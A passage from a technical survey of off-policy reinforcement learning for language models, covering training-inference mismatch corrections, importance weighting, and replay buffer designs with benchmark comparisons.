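$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

The expected log ratio per token is never positive, so the logarithm of the weight drifts downwards in proportion to the answer's length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 400-token answer accumulates 8 nats, which puts a typical sequence weight at about 1/3,000. The weights still average 1 over all possible answers, but only because a few rare answers have enormous weights. Li and colleagues measured a total of 8.9 nats on long answers in their experiment.

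### What rounding alone does to a training run

Zhong and colleagues built an inference engine, VeXact, that uses the trainer's kernels and a fixed order of summation, so the engine and the trainer compute identical log-probabilities. They trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with one update per batch, which ruled out lag as a factor. With the ordinary engine vLLM, the training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.753. The final score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact.

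The mismatch did much less damage in other experiments. Li and colleagues used an ordinary engine for their on-policy run without trouble, but the run lasted only 40 steps and its answers had at most 377 tokens, whereas Zhong and colleagues allowed 20,480. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with an 8-bit sampler and no correction, and it remained stable. They argue that the bias accumulates, so a mild mismatch takes more steps to cause a collapse. A short trial run is therefore weak evidence that a mismatch is harmless.

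### Two possible denominators

When GRPO makes several updates per batch, it uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its old one. The trainer can recompute the old probability with the old weights, which gives π_old, or use the value from μ that was logged during generation. Zhong and colleagues compared the two using Qwen3-1.7B and four updates per batch. With VeXact, where the two values are the same, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed values, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and logged values, it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse.

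Recomputing the probabilities in the trainer fails because it leaves out the difference between the trainer's software and the inference engine's. The ratio starts at exactly 1 for every token, even one that the engine sampled with a very different probability. For the same reason, KL estimates based on this ratio stayed almost flat while the reward was already falling.

Logged probabilities give the correct denominator, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the model. An update that raises a token's probability there may not raise it in the inference engine. Zhong and colleagues found that 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage over the first ten steps of a run, compared with none when using VeXact. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) addresses this problem because a deployed model runs on the inference engine. Its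 method checks each candidate update against the remaining gap before accepting it, which improved reasoning scores and stability with an 8-bit sampler.

### An objective with three policies

The *decoupled objective* uses both old probabilities. For one token with advantage $A$, it is

$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu},\,C\Big)\times\min\Big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\Big),\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

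The first factor corrects the software gap. Truncated importance sampling caps this factor at $C$ to stop rare tokens from dominating. Some versions instead mask the token when the first ratio leaves a set interval. The second factor is the usual clipped objective.

| Ratio | Gap that it covers |
|---|---|
| π_old / μ | Software differences at identical weights |
| π_θ / π_old | All updates since generation |
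| π_θ / μ | Both together |
| π_θ / trainer just before this batch | Only the updates made on this batch |

Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* why one limit on the combined ratio is not enough. Limits on the software ratio should be symmetric around 1 because errors in either direction are equally undesirable, whereas clipping depends on the sign of the advantage. Suppose a token with positive advantage has a software ratio of 1.25 and an update ratio of 0.9. The combined ratio is 1.125, which is inside the usual clipping limit of 1.2 even though the two systems' probabilities differ by a quarter. Another such token might have ratios of 1.09 and 1.15. Neither is large, but their product is about 1.25, so a single limit of 1.2 would remove the token's gradient.

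In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the decoupled objective came close to VeXact when they also rejected whole answers with a large accumulated software gap. Rejecting answers based on π_old/μ worked better than using π_θ/μ. They needed VeXact as a reference run to judge which settings worked, and most teams don't have one.

### When the old weights are gone

Computing π_old requires the trainer to run the old weights, but an asynchronous trainer may have overwritten them by the time a rollout arrives. If the trainer uses newer weights instead, the first ratio also includes some of the lag. The product of the two ratios is still correct, but each ratio's limit no longer applies to the gap it was set for.

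Guan and colleagues describe three ways to get the exact values: keep copies of old weights and reload them, run a second model just for this purpose, or pause generation before each update and score the unfinished answers. Keeping copies took 40 GB of ordinary memory and 25 extra seconds for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 76 GB and 150 extra seconds for a 30-billion-parameter one. Running a second model made the training stage 7% shorter or 7% longer, depending on how they divided the processors.

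Their approximation, which uses fewer resources, replaces π_old with a model whose weights are a moving average of recent versions. If rollouts are up to $W$ updates old, they set the decay to $W/(W+2)$, which makes the average age $W/2$, the middle of the range. When masking and clipping leave fewer than 90% of tokens active, the moving average restarts from the current weights. The approximation took 8 GB and 8 seconds for the smaller model, and 15 GB and 34 seconds for the larger.

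The benefit varied by task. On the delivery tasks of VitaBench, a test of models that use tools, the smaller model scored 19.6% with a newer version in place of π_old, 25.9% with the moving average and 27.3% with exact values. On the retail tasks of another benchmark, τ²-Bench, the scores were 64.0%, 65.7% and 66.2%, in the same order.

Interpolating between the probabilities of μ and π_θ takes even less compute, but it adds no information. If the stand-in for π_old is $\mu^{\alpha}\pi_\theta^{1-\alpha}$, the two ratios become $\rho^{1-\alpha}$ and $\rho^{\alpha}$, where $\rho = \pi_\theta/\mu$ is the combined ratio. Both depend only on $\rho$, so the method amounts to changing the limits on $\rho$.

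With a replay buffer, the simplest solution is to compute π_old when a rollout first arrives, if the matching weights are still loaded, and store it beside the logged value. The trainer can then reuse both values however old the rollout becomes. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the extra forward pass takes about a quarter of the training computation, assuming a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward one.

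### Answers written by several versions

Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, examine which behaviour policy to use when the generator switches to newer weights partway through an answer. A single policy for the whole batch does not work, because two versions may have drawn the same token after the same prompt with different probabilities. Each rollout therefore needs its own:

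$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{v(t)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $v(t)$ is the version that generated token $t$. If version 7 generated the first 3,000 tokens and version 9 the rest, the first 3,000 denominators come from version 7 and the others from version 9. The weighted estimate remains unbiased as long as the time of the switch doesn't depend on later tokens. The engine's log already contains the right denominators, but recomputing π_old requires the version numbers and both versions' weights.

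Mixed answers may even have less variable weights than answers written entirely by the older version, because their later tokens come from a policy closer to the current one. Tong and colleagues derive this from an upper bound on the variance, so it isn't guaranteed.

### Reducing the gap at its source

The simplest engineering remedy is to switch from BF16 to FP16. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP16 uses 5 and 10, so its steps are eight times finer. Small gradients can round to zero in FP16 because its range is narrower, so the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. Standard training software already supports this scaling.

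Qi, Liu and colleagues found that the gap over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. To test the effect on training, they chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO's accuracy on these problems peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Masking whole answers kept BF16 training stable and reached 95% on these problems and 34% on AIME 2024. In FP16, a plain importance-weighted policy gradient reached 99% on these problems and 39% on AIME 2024.

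The same study stabilized BF16 training by generating answers in 32-bit precision, but this made generation nearly three times slower. FP16 did not slow generation, though values in very large models may exceed its range.

For mixture-of-experts models, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) records which experts the inference engine chose and makes the trainer use the same ones. Gradients still flow through the router, so it can keep learning. They report more stable training and a much smaller gap between the engine's probabilities and the trainer's. Logging four experts in each of 24 layers adds 96 bytes per token, at one byte per expert.

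Routing is probably only part of the problem. Yu and colleagues found that even where both systems chose the same experts in every layer, log-probabilities varied about three times as much as in the model without experts. Different expert choices earlier in the text may account for some of this variation, and replaying the routes would remove that part.

### Calibrated importance sampling

When a gap remains, a fixed cap on π_old/μ treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. Let $p$ be the token's probability under π_old, and let $d$ be its odds under π_old divided by its odds under μ. Yu and colleagues show that

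$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}=p+(1-p)\,d$$

Suppose the two systems' odds differ by a factor of four. The ratio is 3.7 when $p=0.1$ but only 1.03 when $p=0.99$. A fixed cap of 2 would therefore reduce the first weight and leave the second unchanged, even though the odds differ by the same factor in both cases. In the reported measurements, the spread of log $d$ changed by less than a factor of two across confidence levels, while the spread of the log-ratio changed by a factor of more than 100,000.

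Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) therefore limits $d$ to $1+\lambda$, which is the same as using the weight

$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu},\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\Big)$$

With the paper's setting of λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 at $p=0.1$ and 1.023 at $p=0.99$, so it reduces both weights in the example. The method replaces $1-p$ with 0.005 whenever $1-p$ is below that value, because otherwise the cap would reduce weights because of rounding in the stored log-probabilities.

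The experiments used three mixture-of-experts models trained on grade-school mathematics problems, with three runs per method. The table shows average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. IcePop masks tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
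| Exact ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

CIS has the highest average on every model, but its lead over IcePop is less than one point, and the standard deviation of the averages between runs was as high as about 0.7 points. FP16 gave weak results here, whereas Qi, Liu and colleagues reported large gains from it, including on a mixture-of-experts model. Part of the difference may arise because finer rounding does not force the two systems to choose the same experts.

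### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin correct the drift with *score centering*, which doesn't use ratios. In the three-token example, the pushes of +0.7 and −0.3 on the score of "yes" averaged −0.1 in the old data. Score centering subtracts that average, which turns the pushes into +0.8 and −0.2. Since "yes" appears a fifth of the time, they now cancel: 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

The correction is the same whichever token the engine drew, so rare tokens cannot produce enormous weights. However, it requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. At eight bytes per entry, this takes about 34 gigabytes. Storing only 32 tokens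 per position worked as well in their tests.

The advantage of score centering appeared only when quantization was severe. With an 8-bit sampler that stored its memory of earlier tokens as 4-bit integers, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 30% training accuracy with score centering and 12% with a capped ratio. All other methods ended below 5%. When the memory was stored in 4-bit floating point instead, score centering reached 52% and the capped ratio 51%.

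### A fixed gap and a moving gap

Score centering removes the drift but still measures which tokens earn rewards under μ, not under π. This matters little when the two policies are close but more as training moves π away from μ, which is why Li and colleagues' discrepancy-lag correction (DLC) uses centering for the software gap and a clipped ratio π_θ/π_old for the lag. DLC also copies the current weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below half the batch. As a fraction of the batch, this size is 1 divided by the average squared lag ratio.

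The table shows test accuracy after 40 steps on Countdown. The stale sampler kept its initial weights throughout, except where DLC updated them.

| Correction | Quantized sampler, 0.6B model | Stale sampler, 0.6B model | Stale sampler, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped ratio π_θ/μ | 43.2% | 20.9% | 0.5% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% | not tested |
| DLC | same as centering | 31.7% | 51.9% |
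| On-policy training | 46.5% | 46.5% | 57.6% |

Centering alone was enough to handle the quantized sampler's fixed gap, but not the stale sampler's growing one. On the smaller model, DLC did no better than combining a capped ratio with centering. On the larger model, DLC did better because it copied the weights. Each DLC run copied them once, and without that copy two of the three runs fell below the model's initial accuracy. These were short runs on a single puzzle, so the threshold of one half is only a starting point for other systems.

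Copying weights to the sampler reduces the lag of future rollouts but not of those already in a buffer. For samplers that change weights during generation, Li and colleagues propose checking each answer's effective sample size before training on it. A replay system that stores the probabilities under π_old can run the same check each time it draws an old rollout.

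## Building the buffer: what to store, drop and replay

A replay buffer needs rules for what counts as one entry, when to delete an entry, how to combine old entries with fresh rollouts, and which entries to replay. Yoo and colleagues tested these rules one at a time, which makes their rollout-level buffer a good design to start from. Each training step works as follows:

1. The current model generates 2,048 rollouts, eight for each of 256 prompts, and the trainer computes their advantages.
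2. The trainer drops every group whose answers are all right or all wrong.
3. It draws old rollouts from the buffer, half as many as there are fresh survivors, favouring those with large advantages.
4. It makes a GRPO update on the fresh and old rollouts together. The token ratios of the old ones use the probabilities stored when the model generated them.
5. It adds the fresh survivors to the buffer, labelled with the current step, and deletes rollouts more than ten steps old.

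During the first 20 steps, the trainer fills the buffer without replaying anything.

### Whole groups or single rollouts

GRPO computes advantages within a group, so the group is the natural unit to store. Replaying the whole group also keeps updates that make responses more likely in balance with those that make them less likely. But replaying a group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones uses most of the computation on the wrong ones. A buffer that stores single rollouts can replay the correct answer without the other seven.

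Storing single rollouts instead of whole groups made little difference by itself. Yoo and colleagues tested both with random draws from the buffer and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.94% with groups, 16.19% with single rollouts and 15.75% for GRPO without replay. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance. The main reason to store single rollouts is to let the trainer prioritize some answers in a group over others.

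### A limit on age or on capacity

In a buffer with a fixed capacity, how old the rollouts get depends on how many each step adds. Of 2,048 rollouts per step, an average of 692 passed the filter with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 999 with the 4-billion-parameter model. A buffer of 10,000 rollouts would hold about the last 14 steps for the smaller model and the last 10 for the larger, and these numbers would change as the model improved. An age limit controls staleness directly. A capacity limit makes memory use predictable, but memory was not a constraint here because the buffer never used more than 6 GiB of ordinary memory.

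Yoo and colleagues varied the age limit with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, using one run per setting. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts.

| Age limit | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.75% | 27.64% |
| 1 step | 16.49% | 29.59% |
| 10 steps | 16.58% | 32.35% |
| 30 steps | 16.01% | 27.34% |
| 60 steps | 15.28% | 26.66% |

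At 60 steps, replay did worse than no replay even though clipping affected less than 1% of the replayed data, so a low clipping rate is poor evidence that old data is harmless.

Exponential decay is a softer alternative. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on games, mathematics and tasks that require several rounds of web search or other actions. Their method, FreshPER, gives each stored episode the priority

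$$p=(|R|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\text{age}/\tau}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\epsilon$ a small constant and τ the decay time. They chose the exponential because a bound on the effective sample size shrinks exponentially as the policies move apart. When the buffer is full, it deletes the entry with the lowest priority.

The decay was essential in their experiments. On a question-answering task with a search engine, the model answered 50.8% of questions correctly without replay, 33.6% with prioritized replay and no decay, and 74.2% with decay. The best decay rate depended on the task. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle scored from −1 to 3, the peak score was 2.30 with τ at 500 steps, 1.50 at 1,000 and −0.90 at 1,500. With τ at 500, a priority takes about 350 steps to halve, while the buffer of Yoo and colleagues deletes everything after ten steps, and neither number is a safe default for another system.

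### Fresh rollouts kept whole or mixed into one pool

DQN stored new experience in memory and drew every batch from it. If a language-model trainer does the same with ten steps of stored rollouts, only about one in eleven rollouts in a uniformly drawn batch is fresh. In the design above, every fresh rollout that isn't dropped enters the update, so two in three rollouts in the update are fresh.

Yoo and colleagues compared the two arrangements with the same batch size and the same priority rule. At 0.6 billion parameters, the average accuracies differed by 0.29 points. At 4 billion, the pool scored 23.54%, while GRPO without replay scored 26.71%. These were again single runs, but two simpler pooled buffers also scored below GRPO at that size, by 0.83 and 1.82 points averaged over three runs.

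Pooling can still save computation. The uniform first-in, first-out buffer of Arnal and colleagues is a pool, and it did so by letting them generate fewer rollouts. Yoo and colleagues generated the same number of fresh rollouts in every run, so their pool didn't have this saving to make up for the use of older data. Training on all the fresh data is the better choice when the aim is higher accuracy from a fixed number of steps.

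Drawing too many prompts from the buffer can hurt training even when few of the rollouts are old. In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) took half the prompts in each batch from a buffer and combined one stored rollout with seven new ones for each of those prompts, so only one rollout in sixteen was old. When they took three quarters of the prompts from the buffer, the model did worse than with on-policy training, although fewer than a tenth of the rollouts were old. The cause may have been the narrower range of prompts, since the buffer holds only those that the model has already solved at least once.

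### Uniform or prioritized draws

A uniform draw has no settings to tune and treats every stored rollout alike. Prioritized sampling spends the replay budget on rollouts that seem more informative. In the rollout-level buffer, the chance of drawing rollout $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{|A_i|^{\alpha}}{\sum_j|A_j|^{\alpha}}$$

where the sum covers the whole buffer. With $\alpha=0$ the draw is uniform, and with $\alpha=1$ it is proportional to the size of the advantage. Yoo and colleagues use 0.5.

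If one answer in a group of eight is correct, and rewards are +1 for correct and −1 for wrong, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.661. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.75/0.661 ≈ 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.661 ≈ −0.38. The correct answer's advantage is seven times as large in magnitude, so at $\alpha=0.5$ the trainer draws it √7 ≈ 2.6 times as often as each wrong answer. Because there are seven wrong answers, the correct one makes up only 27% of the draws from this group, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling. At $\alpha=1$ it would make up half.

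The rule works the same way for a single wrong answer among seven correct ones. In a group with four of each, every advantage has size 1, so the trainer draws all eight equally often. The rule therefore favours rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones. Before training, the highest-priority groups mostly contained rare successes. In the 4-billion-parameter model, correct answers were the minority in 99% of these groups.

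The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 16.58% with this priority, 16.19% with uniform draws of single rollouts, and 16.04% with a priority based on the group's standard deviation, which favours prompts that about half the rollouts solve. The share of problems solved at least once rose more, from about 29% with either alternative to 32.35%.

Tests of the settings suggest caution about such differences. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 lowered average accuracy to 15.96%, and using equal numbers of replayed and fresh rollouts lowered it to 15.99%, but making both changes together gave 16.53%. If each change really reduced accuracy, combining them would probably not have brought it back nearly to its original level. Random variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

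### The gains compared with the spread between runs

For the main comparison, Yoo and colleagues trained each model three times. The table gives mean accuracy on the five benchmarks and the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | GRPO | With replay | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.18 ± 0.19 | 11.79 ± 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.86 ± 0.10 | 16.46 ± 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.77 ± 0.98 | 29.43 ± 2.25 | 1.66 |

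The largest gain, 1.66 points for the largest model, is the least certain because the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. The two smaller gains are several times their standard errors, which are about 0.18 points for the smallest model and 0.12 for the middle one. At 4 billion parameters, the evidence is stronger for the share of problems solved at least once, which rose from 42.0% to 48.9%, or about three standard errors. All these comparisons are approximate because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

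Replay also added training work, making each step take 24% longer for the 4-billion-parameter model. With the same training compute as the full GRPO run, the replay runs led by 0.75 points on the four competition benchmarks after seeing 86% as many prompts. In a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller batch, replay gained only 0.13 points. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the stronger model had fewer hard prompts that it solved only rarely, but one run is not enough to establish this. None of their reported runs continued past step 200.

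### Five other designs

Other buffers differ mainly in which successes and failures they keep. *RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stores earlier answers to every prompt, right or wrong, and replays up to eight of them alongside eight new ones. *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) completed one training run, sampled 64 answers per question from the resulting model and kept the correct ones. It then restarted training from the original model, adding two stored answers to every 16 new ones.

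ExGRPO stores correct answers from the current run and sorts their prompts by the latest success rate. It favours prompts that the model solves about half the time, and for each one it replays the stored answer with the lowest *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. It removes a prompt from the buffer once the model solves it in every attempt.

In *Buffer Matters*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep hard prompts for later attempts and reuse groups from the last three steps that had intermediate success rates. Their method is called Batch Adaptation Policy Optimization (BAPO). Balanced Policy Optimization with Adaptive Clipping, an unrelated method with the same abbreviation, changes the clipping limits and has no such buffer.

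| Method | What it stores | How it chooses | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePO, Li and colleagues | All earlier answers | Most recent or highest reward, depending on the model | 32.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks | 30.9%, Dr. GRPO |
| RLEP, Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers from a finished run | At random | 39.9% on AIME 2024 | 38.2%, tuned DAPO |
| ExGRPO, Zhan and colleagues | Correct answers to partly solved prompts | Half-solved prompts, lowest entropy | 48.3% on six mathematics benchmarks | 45.3%, on-policy |
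| BAPO, Wan and colleagues | Hard prompts and recent groups | New attempts at hard prompts, random recent groups | 56.0% on five mathematics benchmarks | 51.6%, GRPO |
| FreshPER, Ma and colleagues | Whole episodes | Reward size and age | 74.2% on search questions | 50.8%, REINFORCE++ |

The gains in these rows are not comparable because the models and tests differ and the baselines vary in strength. RePO's best-known result is a gain of 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 17.4% to 35.8%. But the same model reached 30.9% with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes two normalizations, and adding replay to Dr. GRPO gained only 1.3 points. In Wan and colleagues' test on another model, RePO scored 50.5%, about a point below GRPO.

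RLEP reached its baseline's best AIME 2024 score after 135 steps instead of 380. The 135 steps exclude the first run, which had to finish before the second could start. The method suits a team that already has a finished run and plans to train again. FreshPER made two replay updates for each fresh one, so it trained about three times as much per round of generation as its baseline. FreshPER's results are also peak scores, which favor runs whose scores fluctuate widely.

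ExGRPO's sensitivity test suggests that such comparisons are noisy. The method chooses among success rates using a bell curve centred on one half. At the default width of 1, the curve is nearly flat over the possible range, so a prompt solved once in eight attempts gets 93% of the weight of one solved half the time. Widening the curve to 1.5 raises this only to 97%, but average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 46.2%. If that drop is mostly chance, a three-point gain over the on-policy baseline may also be partly chance.

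These studies also give conflicting results on what to replay. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Li and colleagues got 35.8% from replaying the most recent answers, 30.6% from random ones, 28.4% from those with the highest rewards and 28.2% without replay. With Qwen3-1.7B, replaying the answers with the highest rewards gave the best result, 43.6%, followed by recent answers at 42.3%. Recency was the only rule that did well on both models, so it is a sensible first choice for anyone who can't test several rules.

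### Choosing by outcome changes the distribution

Token ratios give an exact correction only if μ alone determined which answers reached the trainer. Suppose a buffer keeps and replays answer $y$ with relative frequency $s(y)$. The trainer then receives answers in proportion to $\mu(y)s(y)$, so an exact correction must also divide by $s(y)$. The replayed sample is biased even if the model has not changed and every token ratio is 1.

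In the group with one correct answer, the eight advantages average zero, but drawing them by priority with $\alpha=0.5$ raises the average to 0.27 × 2.65 − 0.73 × 0.38 ≈ 0.45. Replay therefore tends to raise the probability of whatever the old model wrote for that prompt. For a group with one wrong answer, the average is −0.45, so replay tends to lower that probability.

Prioritized replay in video games corrects for this with the weight

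$$\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

for a buffer of $N$ entries, where β runs from 0 for no correction to 1 for a full one. Yoo and colleagues leave it out on purpose. At full strength, the expected update would be the same as with uniform draws, which scored lower in their test. Ma and colleagues tried a partial correction, with β at 0.4, on a small navigation game. The peak success rate hardly changed, at 28.1% instead of 26.6%, but it lasted to the end of training, whereas the uncorrected run declined.

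Reweighting cannot restore answers that the buffer never stored. Suppose a model solves a problem by a sound method in half of its answers and guesses in the other half. The sound method succeeds 90% of the time and guessing 10%, so the mean reward is 0.5. In fresh data, guesses have an average advantage of 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.4, so training discourages guessing. If the buffer stores only correct answers, the only guesses in it are lucky ones, each with an advantage of +0.5, so replaying them encourages guessing. The fresh rollouts in the batch still discourage it, which limits the damage.

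Zhan and colleagues observed something similar, which they call a snowball effect. Their model began writing invalid blocks of code in its answers to mathematics problems, and they traced this to high-entropy answers in the buffer. They replay the lowest-entropy answer because correct answers whose reasoning a larger model judged sound tended to have lower entropy. Zhang and colleagues found no measurable benefit from replaying failures as well. They suggest that errors vary so much between models and stages of training that the current model learns little from old ones.

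Dropping groups with identical rewards also selects data by outcome, but it doesn't change the direction of the update because the advantages in those groups are all zero.

### Advantages from an older success rate

Token ratios also don't correct the stored advantages, which were computed from the old model's success rate. Suppose the old model succeeded in one of eight attempts and the current model succeeds in six of eight. The stored correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, but at the current success rate it should have 0.58. The stored wrong answers have −0.38 and should have −1.73. Because the current model usually succeeds, replay with the old advantages reinforces the correct answer too strongly and penalizes the wrong ones too weakly.

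Yoo and colleagues keep the old advantages and rely on the age limit to ensure that none is more than ten steps out of date. New answers to the same prompts would come too late to update them. The training set has about 40,000 prompts and each step uses 256, so one pass takes about 157 steps, and a stored rollout expires long before its prompt is used again.

ExGRPO recomputes the advantage by comparing the stored answer with seven new ones. This removes nearly all of the error, but also most of the saving. When half the prompts come from the buffer, the model generates 960 rollouts per batch instead of 1,024, about 6% fewer. The method is better understood as a way to choose training data than as a way to generate fewer rollouts.

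RLEP also computes advantages over old and new answers together, which helps on prompts that the current model cannot solve. If a group contains only sixteen wrong answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Adding two stored correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of 2.83 and each wrong one −0.35.

Computing one baseline over old and new answers can hurt performance when the old share is large. In RePO, with eight old and eight new answers per prompt, Qwen3-1.7B scored 27.2% with a shared baseline and 43.6% with separate baselines for old and new answers. GRPO without replay scored 39.5%. A shared baseline lets old rewards change the advantages of new answers. Old answers make up half of the group in RePO, compared with an eighth in ExGRPO and a ninth in RLEP. Separate baselines keep the new answers' advantages correct, but the old answers' advantages remain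 out of date.

### Asking old prompts again

A trainer can avoid both off-policy text and outdated advantages by storing prompts instead of answers and having the current model answer them. This requires generating every answer again, but the buffer still reduces wasted effort by returning to a prompt when the model is more likely to learn from it.

BAPO does this with prompts that the model rarely or never solved. The queue holds one batch of them, and the current model periodically tries them again. A new group of rollouts enters training if its success rate is above a threshold but below 100%. Wan and colleagues generated 733,000 rollouts for BAPO, including these retries, which was 8% more than for GRPO. DAPO, which keeps generating until it has enough groups with mixed results, used 1.92 million rollouts and scored 54.2%, compared with BAPO's 56.0%. After three passes through the data,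 BAPO had made progress on 31% of the problems that the model could not solve at first, compared with 19% for GRPO.

The new attempts seem to matter more than the reused answers. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.3% with the full method, 51.6% without the reused groups and 47.8% without the new attempts, compared with 49.4% for GRPO. On geometry problems, removing either part brought the score below GRPO's. Both parts help fill the batch, so a smaller batch may explain some of that loss.

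### Restarting from the model's own partial solutions

*Thinking Seeds* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reuses the beginnings of old answers. Every few steps, the current model writes answers for the next several batches. The first batch goes directly into training. When a later batch is due, the trainer cuts each answer short, and the updated model writes the rest.

Restarting from partial answers addresses another limitation of token ratios. A ratio corrects for the choice of one token, but the old model also wrote the text before that token, which the current model might rarely produce. In a restarted answer, the current model generates every token after the restart point. However, this changes the objective, because the model now learns to finish partial solutions as well as to solve problems from the start.

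Starting from text written by an earlier version of the model can also lead to solutions that the final version would miss. In one test, an earlier version wrote the first half of each answer and the final version completed it. With eight or more attempts per problem, the two together solved more of the difficult problems than the final version alone.

On six mathematics benchmarks, restarting raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.30% to 51.16% with the best setting tried. Every other setting in the tests of cut-off point and refresh interval also beat on-policy training. In those runs, the trainer updated the model on both the old beginnings and the new text, using token ratios for the old beginnings. A code-generation experiment compared this with updating on the new text alone. On-policy training scored 48.58%, restarting with updates on both scored 50.20%, and restarting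 with updates on the new text alone scored 52.19%.

With answers cut in half and a refresh every eight steps, a model trained with restarting generates 1.44 times as many tokens as in on-policy training, and each step takes 10 to 20% longer. Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so smaller differences, such as a gain of 0.7 points on a second mathematics model, may be due to chance.

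## Weighting old rollouts by importance

Once a buffer holds old rollouts and their recorded probabilities, the trainer has to decide how much each one should count. The exact weight comes from splitting an average under π into the answers that μ can produce and those it cannot. For any quantity $f(y)$, such as an answer's contribution to the gradient,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]=\sum_{y:\,\mu(y)>0}\mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\;+\sum_{y:\,\mu(y)=0}\pi(y)\,f(y)$$

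The first sum is the average of $w f$ over old rollouts, where $w=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is the sequence weight, the product of all token ratios. The second sum covers answers that only $\pi$ can produce. These answers never appear in the old rollouts, so no weight can correct for their absence. The weighted average is therefore unbiased only if $\mu$ gives positive probability to every answer that $\pi$ can produce.

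Top-p sampling breaks this condition, as when it removed "yes" in the earlier example. If only "yes" earns a reward, the weighted estimate of the expected reward is 0 instead of 0.3. The share of π's answers that μ cannot produce grows with answer length. If a sampling filter removes 0.1% of π's probability at each step, μ can produce only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the 1,000-token answers π would write.

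Sampling from the full distribution ensures that μ can produce any answer π can, because a language model gives every token some probability. A finite buffer can still miss answers that matter. An answer with a probability of one in a million under μ and one in a hundred under π needs a weight of 10,000, but most buffers will not contain it.

### Why the exact weight fails on long answers

Suppose the logarithms of an answer's token ratios are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%. The logarithm of the importance weight $w$ is the sum of these logarithms, so its variance $s^2$ is 0.0025 times the number of tokens, which is 2.5 for 1,000 tokens and 10 for 4,000.

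The *effective sample size* measures the damage. For a batch of $B$ rollouts with weights $w_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

and lies between 1 and $B$. Four equal weights give an ESS of 4, while weights of 4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give about 1.8. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, point out that the variance of the weighted gradient is roughly the variance of one rollout's gradient divided by the ESS, if weights and gradients are only weakly correlated.

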